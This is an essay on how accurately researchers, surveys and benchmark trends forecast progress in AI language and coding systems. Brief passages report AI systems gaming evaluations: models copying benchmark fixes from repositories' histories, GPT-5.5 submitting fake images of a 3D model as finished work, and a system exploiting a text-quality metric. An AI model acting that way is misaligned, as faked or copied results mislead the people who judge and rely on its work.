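The total was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. Levermore noted that text generation and coding had advanced faster than forecast, and game-playing and robotics more slowly. On the straight-line reading, the researchers expected about two of the eight milestones in the table to be met by then, and he judged that four had been. They expected about four of the ten milestones for games and robots, and he judged that one had been met, winning at poker. AI had not beaten the best human players at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, though the median researcher had been 90% sure that it would within six years.

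In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander made a separate count and got similar results, with six milestones that came earlier than the 50% date and six that came later. Scorers do not always agree on which milestones have been met. Alexander counted the history essay as achieved in 2023, exactly on time, but Levermore did not count it in February of that year. Zhang and colleagues thought AI had mastered a set of old Atari games in 2020, but Levermore and Alexander both still listed that milestone as unmet. Levermore's 90% range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15, which is so wide that the researchers could look either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

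### The same milestones after ten years

The other half of the 2016 respondents estimated the chance of reaching milestones within 10 years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The verdicts below are new judgments made in December 2026, not Levermore's or Alexander's, and cover only the eight milestones for language, code and songs.

| Milestone | Median chance by 2026 | Feasible by 2026? | Squared gap |
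| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Python programs | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Translation | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Easily googled factual questions | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Easily googled open-ended questions | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| High-school history essay | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Top 40 song | 27.5% | Unclear | 0.08 if no, 0.53 if yes |
| Bestselling fiction | 1% | Unclear | 0.00 if no, 0.98 if yes |

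The first six have now clearly been met. The essay had only to pass plagiarism detectors, which look for copied text, so it counts even though software can now often recognise AI writing. The song and the novel are harder to judge, because they had only to be good enough to reach a chart, and actually reaching one also depends on fame and promotion.

The respondents expected AI to reach about three of the eight milestones by 2026, and it has reached at least six. If neither the song nor the novel counts as reached, their Brier score is 0.25, the same as answering 50% to every question. The score worsens to 0.31 if only the song counts and to 0.43 if both do.

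The people who named years do better on the same eight milestones. Their medians imply a 65% chance each of reaching the essay and translation milestones by 2026, and a 90% chance for the factual questions. They score 0.16 if the novel doesn't count, whether or not the song does, and 0.26 if both count. Both halves came from the same group of researchers, who were randomly assigned one form of the question.

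### How the wording moved the dates

Researchers asked how long it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of producing a Top 40 song answered ten years. Those asked for the probability within ten years answered 27.5%. If the form of the question made no difference, they should have answered about 50%. AI Impacts found that people generally gave more pessimistic forecasts when asked for probabilities. Levermore checked ten of the milestones and found this pattern in only five. Three showed no difference, and two showed the reverse.

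This explains why people quote different dates from the same survey. Alexander remarked that the researchers got the essay exactly right, but the 2023 forecast he used comes only from the half of respondents who named years. Grace and colleagues combined both halves and got 2026.

The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median, across respondents, of each of the two numbers that set a curve's shape and scale, because earlier research suggested that this gives more accurate forecasts. In their reanalysis of the 2016 answers, the 50% date for Python is late 2024 with the averaging method, about three years too late, and 2031 with the median method, about ten years too late.

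The largest effect was on answers to much more general questions. Most respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. A smaller group estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median chance of automating all tasks within 20 years was 10%, but the median chance for all jobs was 0.01%.

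Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they do not know the reason, but they offer several candidates:

- Respondents who got the question about jobs had first considered four particular ones, namely truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, and then had to think of a job that machines would take over very late. Thinking of examples may have made full automation seem harder.
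- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Some people may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

Alexander suspects that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. Someone who had invented a new vision program might never have thought about the automation of all work before the survey, and a small change of wording can easily change such a person's answer. This seems right for the general questions but less convincing for the milestones, many of which were close to the respondents' daily work. Still, the answers about the song show that the milestone forecasts were not very firm either.

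Grace did not treat the results as reliable predictions. In an interview titled *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she argues that such guesses are only weak evidence.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in the autumn of 2019, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. They used 296 responses from researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. They changed the wording so that a milestone had to be "achieved and made public" rather than merely feasible, and they replaced the high-school essay with a ten-page essay for a college class. Both changes should have made the forecast dates later.

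Even so, the 50% date moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that the two surveys shared. Among the language milestones, writing a bestselling novel changed the most, from 2059 to 2034 under the median method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress with transformers such as BERT may have been the reason. If so, some researchers had noticed the progress in neural language processing well before GPT-3.

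The researchers had not noticed how fast code generation was improving. Among those newly contacted, 11 named years for the Python milestone, and their median for a 50% chance was ten years, the same as in 2016. The Codex paper appeared less than two years after the survey. The 23 who gave probabilities instead were somewhat closer, with a median chance of 40% within five years.

The team also surveyed the 2016 respondents again and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their forecast for when machines could do every task moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people that could be chance. Those who named years for milestones also gave somewhat longer times than before. The shift to earlier dates in the main survey may therefore be due more to new respondents than to researchers changing their minds.

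By January 2022, progress had if anything been slower than the 2016 respondents expected. According to Zhang and colleagues, the forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by then, and two had been, both of them games. But they added that several language milestones might already be feasible, and that as far as they knew nobody had tested recent models on them.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

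Grace's team repeated the survey from June to August 2022 with 738 researchers, most of them new. The team kept all 32 milestones, including any that AI had already reached. Here are the 50% dates from both surveys, beside Alexander's judgment of when AI reached each milestone.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved, according to Alexander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
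| Simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Easily googled factual questions | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Easily googled open-ended questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

If Alexander is right, the 2022 respondents forecast two things that AI could already do. They expected it to write simple Python programs in three years, though Codex had been writing them for a year, and they put poker in the future too, though a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

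Respondents may reasonably have assumed that any task on a list of future milestones had not yet been done, or that the task was harder than it appeared. Read strictly, the Python milestone also may not have been met by Codex, which usually worked from a description in English, whereas the survey specified a system that worked from a definition and examples.

Alexander responds by looking at the milestones that AI reached just after the survey. ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed, and his judges ruled that it met five more milestones. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years, an error that a trick question can't explain.

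He thinks that researchers often pick a number of years that sounds sensible instead of working out a date. They might say "about six years" whenever they are asked about a problem that seems hard but possible. This habit would have made the 2016 respondents look clever and the 2022 respondents look foolish, even if neither group knew more than the other. The median shift in forecast dates between the two surveys was three years later. The dates would have moved six years later if researchers had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept their original dates. The forecast for Python was ten years in both 2016 and 2019, which fits his explanation, but by 2022 it had fallen to three years.

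Respondents to the 2016 survey were about right on the overall pace of progress, but some of that accuracy was probably luck. People from the same population did much worse when they answered the same questions later, with much better evidence available.

In October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. The year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the 2023 survey it was 2047. The dates for individual milestones changed less, by one year on average, with 21 of the 32 becoming earlier and 11 later. The final version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025), compares the dates for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and finds that 15 had become later.

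The 2023 survey also added new programming tasks, including building a website that takes payments, working from specifications without further human help. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing this by 2028. That forecast looks slightly late after the rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent in 2026, but the error is much smaller than those from 2022.

The same people also named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines would take over. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, ahead of the sciences and healthcare. There was a hint of this in 2016, when the median respondent expected machines to replace truck drivers in 10 years, surgeons in 30 and AI researchers in 50. Researchers may know better than others how hard their own work is, or they may see more of its difficulties than of a surgeon's.

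### Researchers are not programmers

None of these surveys sampled ordinary programmers. The 2016 respondents had all published machine-learning research, and 82% worked in universities. Some were statisticians, theoretical computer scientists or neuroscientists. Most presumably wrote code, but few maintained payroll systems or shopping sites for a living.

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a person expected machines to be able to do every task. Where people had studied mattered far more, with a combined forecast of 30 years for those with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 74 years for those with degrees from North America. A veteran's scepticism about AI was therefore not typical of veterans in general, at least on that question.

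There seems to be no comparable survey of working programmers from before Codex, with dated milestones and a known sample. Surveys of whether programmers like AI tools or fear for their jobs would not show how fast they expected progress to be, because a person can expect rapid progress and still feel safe. Most programmers in 2016 may have thought machine-written code was decades away, but the evidence for this is anecdotal.

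## How quickly language and coding tests were passed

A forecaster who trusted neither experts nor enthusiasts could have followed benchmark scores, which are dated and don't depend on how a survey words its questions. The scores gave fair warning of progress on some language tasks, but only months of warning on Winograd schemas. Code generation from plain English had no widely followed trend in scores until 2021.

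### Winograd schemas

The Winograd test, about which a panellist made a two-year prediction in 2017, takes its name from a sentence in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, because people who fear violence have a reason to refuse a permit. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar and word order stay the same, so a program cannot use them to find the answer.

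In 2010, the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the test's creators tried to rule out shortcuts. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule like "pick the nearer noun" would score 50% on average. The creators also barred sentences that word statistics could settle. In one such sentence, a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, and a program could pick "racecar" just because the word often appears with "fast". The remaining sentences seemed to require knowledge of permits, suitcases and college fees. People were supposed to score close to 100%.

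Scores on Winograd schemas barely moved for years. No program did much better than chance at a contest in 2016, and *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives 57.1%, in 2018, as the first better-than-chance result on the original collection. GPT-2 scored 70.7% in February 2019, and another system reached 72.5% in May. In November, RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer that researchers had trained further on similar problems, reached 90.1%.

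A few people had expected programs to pass the test. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that it would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the sentences without understanding them. That April the language researcher Ed Hovy said a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably do it. Eight years later, the graduate student Vid Kocijan and his team reached 72.5%.

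Neither Hofstadter nor Hovy gave a date, but they saw a weakness that the test's creators had missed. People use common sense to understand these sentences, and the creators assumed that a program would need it too. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the creators, now accept that a high score does not show that a program has common sense.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU

GLUE, released in April 2018, averaged a system's scores on nine language tasks. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Some tasks had few training examples, so GLUE's makers expected that a system would need to apply knowledge from one task to another to do well. Their best system scored about 70.

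BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, in October 2018. People with brief training averaged 87.1, and a model called XLNet passed them with 88.4 in June 2019, 14 months after the benchmark's release. One of the tasks consisted of reworked Winograd schemas, on which systems built on BERT at first did no better than always giving the most common answer.

GLUE already had a replacement, SuperGLUE, released in May 2019. It consisted of eight tasks chosen because people still clearly beat BERT on them. The best system in the SuperGLUE paper scored about 71, against 89.8 for people. By October, Google's T5 model had reached 88.9, closing about 95% of the gap in five months. Models did not close the remaining gap of about one point until January 2021.

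In September 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, which shifted testing from sentence understanding to knowledge. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They wanted a test that models could not master by training on thousands of similar examples. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 34.5% for ordinary online workers and 25% for random guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists answering in their own subjects would score 89.8%.

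GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% that December by combining many attempts at each question. That left little room for improvement. Researchers later rechecked a sample of MMLU and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors, so a model with perfect knowledge would be marked wrong on some of them.

### HumanEval and SWE-bench

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on GitHub, which already had solutions to many published exercises. They did not measure how well human programmers do on the problems. The score for a single attempt rose from 28.8% with Codex in July 2021 to 67.0% with GPT-4 in March 2023 and 90.2% with GPT-4o in May 2024.

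HumanEval problems each require one short function, though, while most programming work involves changing existing software. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests this with 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to find what to change. The graders then run tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that nothing else has broken. The best model at launch solved about 2% of the problems, although GPT-4 could already write two-thirds of the HumanEval functions.

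Flaws in SWE-bench caused some of the failures. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of its problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set was about 33% when it was released that August. It then rose quickly before slowing, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

To find out whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It found that at least 59.4% were flawed. For example, one test would run only if the solution contained a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem report never mentioned.

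That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

Models could still pass some flawed problems because their training data included the answers. The projects are public, so their code and later corrections end up in that data. Given a short hint about one problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact correction that the project's developers had made. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the correction or details of the wording for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI.

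The successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation to use the benchmark. A separate audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

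The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports a score of 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, or about 587 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. That is suspiciously high, because OpenAI's more conservative count found 200 of the tasks broken. Even if the model passed all 531 sound tasks, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The model may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' stored histories.

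The progress in programming is real despite the leaks. The 2026 rewrites of Bun and GitHub's agent produced large working programs that no model could have copied from a finished version. But the leaks make the last few points on these benchmarks nearly useless for comparing models.

### Time from release to saturation

No natural cut-off marks when a test is saturated, so the table uses human level where someone measured or estimated it. For the other tests, it uses about 90% for Winograd schemas and HumanEval, and about 80% for the two flawed coding tests.

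| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Human level | Saturating score | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winograd schemas | 2010–11 | About 50% | Near 100% expected | 90.1%, November 2019 | About 9 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | About 70 | 87.1 | 88.4, June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | About 71 | 89.8 | 90.3, January 2021 | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate) | 90.0%, December 2023 | 39 months |
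| HumanEval | July 2021 | 28.8% | Not measured | 90.2%, May 2024 | 34 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | About 33% | Not measured | 80.9%, by February 2026 | At most 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | Not measured | 80.3%, 2026 | About 8 months |

The table only partly supports the common claim that AI passes each new test faster than the last. The time to pass a test fell sharply between Winograd schemas and GLUE, then rose for several years because test makers responded with harder questions. GLUE's 14 months are also hardly comparable with MMLU's three years, because scores on GLUE started just 17 points below human level, while GPT-3 started 46 points below the specialists on MMLU.

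In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind when they introduced Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions to make the latest models fail. They noted that researchers took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six years on the ImageNet photographs, and about one year on GLUE. The comparison is imperfect because the three tests measure different things, and many more people and much more computing power were available by 2018.

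Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, avoided relying on famous examples by collecting 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision. They studied how the record score changed over time, using only histories with at least five records over at least a year. A clustering program sorted the 1,079 histories by shape:

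- 460 (43%) grew fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

Scores on Winograd schemas stayed flat for a long time and then rose suddenly, as they did in more than a fifth of the histories Ott and colleagues studied. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a task will remain hard. The true share of late jumps could be higher, because some histories that had levelled off by 2022 may have jumped later. It could also be lower, because the requirement of five records excludes many tasks on which nobody made progress or nobody tried. In language processing, Ott and colleagues found a slight clustering of large gains around 2018 and 2019, when pretrained transformers arrived.

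A levelled-off curve can mean that systems have reached the top, that methods have stalled or that researchers have lost interest. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed measuring saturation by whether a benchmark can still separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

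$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, SE. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of 1 point. The uncertainty is about 3.4 points, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team called high or very high saturation.

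That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, as if MATH-500 had only about 22. Counting all 500 reduces the uncertainty to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which is low saturation on their scale. When they tested this alternative, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking changed little. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

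The index can also be high when no model has mastered the test. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 when its best models were tied at only about 79%.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was modest and could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this result deserves little weight.

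### High averages and reliable work

Even without cheating, a model can score well on a test by using a shortcut. In one GLUE task, the model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, but in 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed that a simple program could get 53% on this data while seeing only the second sentence. The people who wrote the examples left clues, such as using "never" when they needed a contradiction. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, and Akhtar and colleagues cite research in which models learned to pick correct options without reading the question.

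An average score also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same few questions every time or could occasionally fail on any question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and they asked each model every question six times.

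The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four variants four times. The top five averaged 86% on this score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

One mistake lowers the score sharply under this rule. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its ordinary score is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those tries avoid the mistake, so its consistency score is 33%. A business that runs the same step thousands of times a day may care more about the consistency score.

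The exam does not show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people tried one question from each group, and their average accuracy was 91%, below that of the top models. They answered only once, so their consistency score is unknown. A person with 91% accuracy and independent mistakes would get all four variants right 68% of the time. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes failures more common than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

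Paid work is a harder standard because it combines many steps, and a client may reject the whole result for one bad part. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects well enough for a reasonable client to accept. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the index's 240 projects, which are in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half took a human professional more than 11.5 hours.

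When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The agents still failed on most of the projects, but they improved far faster than early systems did on Winograd schemas.

The rise came only partly from better models. By July the agents worked in a loop in which a second agent inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. Human judges were still needed because, according to 新智元, automatic judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model.

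Other evidence from the same month points to a similar gap between test scores and performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

### The curves as they stood in 2018, 2020 and 2022

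At the end of 2018, extrapolating past scores on the two main language tests gave a much more accurate forecast for GLUE than for Winograd schemas. GLUE scores had risen by about ten points in six months, and a straight line through them would have reached the human level of 87.1 in early 2019, a few months before models did. Accuracy on Winograd schemas had risen from about 50% in 2016 to 57.1%. At that rate it would have reached 90% around 2027, but it did so in 2019.

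One good reason to doubt the slower trend in 2018 was that BERT had improved many different tasks at once, so it might improve others next. But GLUE tested how well systems classified sentences, not whether they could write them, so nobody could have predicted the arrival of ChatGPT from its scores.

By the end of 2020, a reader could have concluded that models would probably pass a new test of language understanding within one or two years. They were nearly at human level on SuperGLUE only a year and a half after its makers had chosen tasks that were hard for BERT. GPT-3 scored far above chance on MMLU without having trained for the test, which was a reason to expect broad knowledge to improve too. Code generation had no comparable record. HumanEval did not exist yet, and GPT-3 would have scored zero on it. People often build a benchmark only once systems show some ability, so long-range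 forecasters may have no past scores to work from in the years when they need them most.

In mid-2022 the curves were much more informative. The best MMLU score had risen from 43.9% in September 2020 to 67.5% in March 2022. A straight line through those scores would have reached the specialists' 89.8% in August 2023, four months before Gemini Ultra did. On HumanEval, a newer version of Codex had reached 47% by July 2022, up from 28.8% a year earlier, and the same method would have predicted 90% in late 2024, about half a year too late. These forecasts are better than many experts managed, but someone choosing the points today already knows that these two lines worked and that the one for Winograd schemas did not.

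The original Codex paper also showed that, with 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, Codex produced at least one correct solution for 70.2% of them. It could often write the right program, but not reliably on the first try. Twenty months later, GPT-4 solved nearly as many with a single attempt at each. Readers who looked only at what Codex usually got right would have missed how close it already was to that level.

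Readers could not have predicted from the HumanEval curve when AI would be able to maintain a large program. Nobody had a good measure of how far away that was until SWE-bench was released in late 2023, with a best score of about 2%.

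## Judging the distance by current tools and unsolved sub-problems

Practitioners had no benchmark for large programs or long essays, so they had to estimate from their own work how long it would take to build systems that could write them. They usually listed what the best current system could not do, recalled how much work the last improvement had taken, and used that to estimate how many years the rest would take.

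Judging the distance by current tools easily produces an answer of "decades". PlinyCompute, Chris Jermaine and Swarat Chaudhuri's system, was limited to 50 or 60 lines of code. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began funding it in 2014 with a four-year, $11 million grant, according to Communications of the ACM. Going from 60 lines to the 535,000 lines of Bun takes about 13 doublings. If each doubling took two years, which might have seemed optimistic after all that work, the wait would be 26 years, or 52 if each took four.

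Neither researcher published such a calculation, but it roughly matches Jermaine's answer. The calculation assumes that future progress will come from the same kind of work as past progress. If someone finds a method that does not build on PlinyCompute at all, the number of doublings no longer matters.

### What the systems got wrong

Practitioners had good reasons for their low opinion of the systems. At a 2018 workshop, the language researcher Yejin Choi showed how a recurrent network had continued a hotel review, and asked on one of her slides whether such networks were "a mouth without a brain". The review recommended the hotel to anyone who wanted to be "in the heart of the action". The network's continuation repeated the phrase but with the opposite advice, "this is not the place for you", and then recommended the hotel to people who wanted to be in the middle of the action. Ana Marasović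 described the talk in The Gradient's *NLP’s generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it*.

Training a network to score better could make its writing worse. In another example from the workshop report, researchers rewarded a system for high scores on METEOR, an automatic measure of text quality. Its scores rose, but it wrote sentences such as "They were to be a of the".

Networks that wrote fluently made things up. Reiter counted an average of 20 factual errors in each basketball report written by a neural network, and compared such a system to a journalist who never lets the facts spoil a good story. Many translation errors were easy to spot because the text turned into nonsense or repeated itself, but a wrong score in a well-written match report looks just like a correct one.

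Errors matter even more in code, because one wrong variable can stop a program from running. Loaiza and colleagues described a system that turned screenshots into working user interfaces with 77% accuracy, but they thought software for soldiers in the field would need 99% or more.

They also reasonably attributed the failures to the many links between distant lines in programs, which recurrent networks tend to lose. They suggested that syntax trees might help, as might an "attention mechanism". The transformer had been published two years earlier, but they saw attention only as an addition to recurrent networks.

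### The parts that seemed to be missing

For prose, the unsolved sub-problems included grammar, meaning, common sense and planning. Manning argued that networks needed some built-in linguistic structure to learn from less data, while Yann LeCun called such structure a "necessary evil". Most of the field sided with Manning, according to The Gradient, although models with built-in structure were not winning on many benchmarks.

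Choi used the headline "Cheeseburger stabbing" to illustrate meaning and common sense. From the grammar, a reader can tell that "cheeseburger" modifies "stabbing", but not who stabbed whom, or why. People know that nobody can stab anyone with a cheeseburger and that stabbing a cheeseburger isn't news, so they guess that two people fought over one. Choi also thought networks needed to practise writing by checking their own text for relevance, style, repetition and contradictions. A network that produced one word after another lacked the separate steps that rule-based systems had for planning what to say.

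Program-synthesis researchers had their own list. In Communications of the ACM, they gave these reasons for thinking that full automation was far off:

- Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT said that programmers often do not document what they wanted a piece of code to do. Without such labels, a computer has no examples of how to get from a request to a program.
- Marc Brockschmidt said that English and input-output examples are both weak ways to specify a program. A formal specification is more exact, but if it takes a long time to write, there is much less point in automating the rest.
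- Chaudhuri said that neural networks are bad at precision. He wanted a network to propose the outline of a program, and a conventional symbolic search to fill in details such as which variable goes where.
- Jermaine said that no system could work out how small pieces of code fit together in a large program.

Jermaine added that nobody was really working on this last problem "because it just seems so hard". The lack of progress is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, since a problem can remain unsolved for years because everyone expects it to be too difficult.

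### The arithmetic of a list

A list of missing parts makes the whole system look much further away than any one part. Suppose a writing system needs five parts, each has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and progress on one has no effect on the others. The chance of having all five in ten years is

$$0.5^5=0.03125$$

or about 3%. If one method supplies all five parts, and that method has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance is 50%.

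The same assumptions can turn ten years into decades. Suppose each part that is still missing has the same chance of arriving every year. Then there is a 50% chance of having any particular part after ten years, but the 50% date for having all five is the solution of

$$\left(1-2^{-t/10}\right)^5=0.5$$

which is about 29 years. A researcher could be quite optimistic about every part and still conclude that the whole system was a generation away.

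A forecaster did not have to be confident in a shared method to avoid this mistake. Suppose they gave only a 20% chance that one method could supply everything, and otherwise expected five separate problems. Their forecast for ten years should have been

$$0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.03125=0.125$$

or 12.5%, four times the answer from the list alone. Most of that chance comes from the possibility they considered unlikely.

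These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody in 2018 had a good way to estimate the probability of discovering a new method, and a list of unsolved problems can also be too short, which makes the forecast date too early. The researchers' lists described real weaknesses, but their forecasts went wrong by assuming that each weakness needed its own solution.

### How predicting words supplied the parts

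*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the translations that appeared on ordinary web pages in GPT-2's training data. One writer quoted the French sentence "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and added "I'm not a fool" in brackets. To predict "fool" reliably in such passages, a model has to learn some French.

The argument also has a mathematical form. A language model's probability for a text $x$ is the product of its probabilities for the symbols $s_1$ to $s_n$ in turn:

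$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

When a text contains a question followed by its answer, a system trained only to answer questions learns from predicting the symbols in the answer, while a language model learns from predicting every symbol in the text, including those in the answer. A model that predicted every symbol as well as possible would therefore also predict the answers as well as possible.

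This does not show that training will come close to that ideal. In early experiments, Radford and colleagues found that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labelled examples. The method needed a lot of text and computation, so a researcher who tried it on a small scale could reasonably have given up.

To get varied text, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. On a test that involved answering questions about a document, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples.

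GPT-2 was also much better at using earlier context. LAMBADA is a test in which people need at least about 50 words of context to guess the last word of a passage. Language models had previously got 19% right, and GPT-2 got 53%. Its score rose to 63% when the researchers stopped it from choosing very common words such as "the", which rarely end these passages. These results came the year after Choi showed the looping hotel review.

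Language models learned grammar from the same training. Bender and Koller are among the best-known critics of claims about these models, but in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) they accept research showing that the models learn a good deal about sentence structure, such as how to match a verb with its subject.

Two speakers at the 2018 workshop came close to describing this solution. Percy Liang said that "any expressive model with enough data will do the job" when the test resembles the training data, but that unfamiliar problems require a better-designed model. Pretraining on data as varied as the web left fewer problems completely unfamiliar. Dan Roth said there would never be enough labelled data for every task, but that existing data contained many weak hints that could replace labels. He expected suitable algorithms to exploit these hints, but it was surprising how many of them a single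 algorithm could use.

### Comments as labels for code

Public code contained similar hints. Python programmers often put a short description, called a docstring, between a function's first line and the code that does the work. A model trained to predict the next symbol therefore processes the description before the matching code. This makes docstrings, which programmers write for each other, training examples for turning English into code.

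Solar-Lezama was right that most code lacks such descriptions. *The Paradox of Function Header Comments* (2024) reports that, on average, about 60% of a project's functions had no documentation. Similarly, *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) found descriptions for only 40% of the roughly 2.6 million functions in NASA's public code, ranging from 16% in Matlab to 56% in Fortran.

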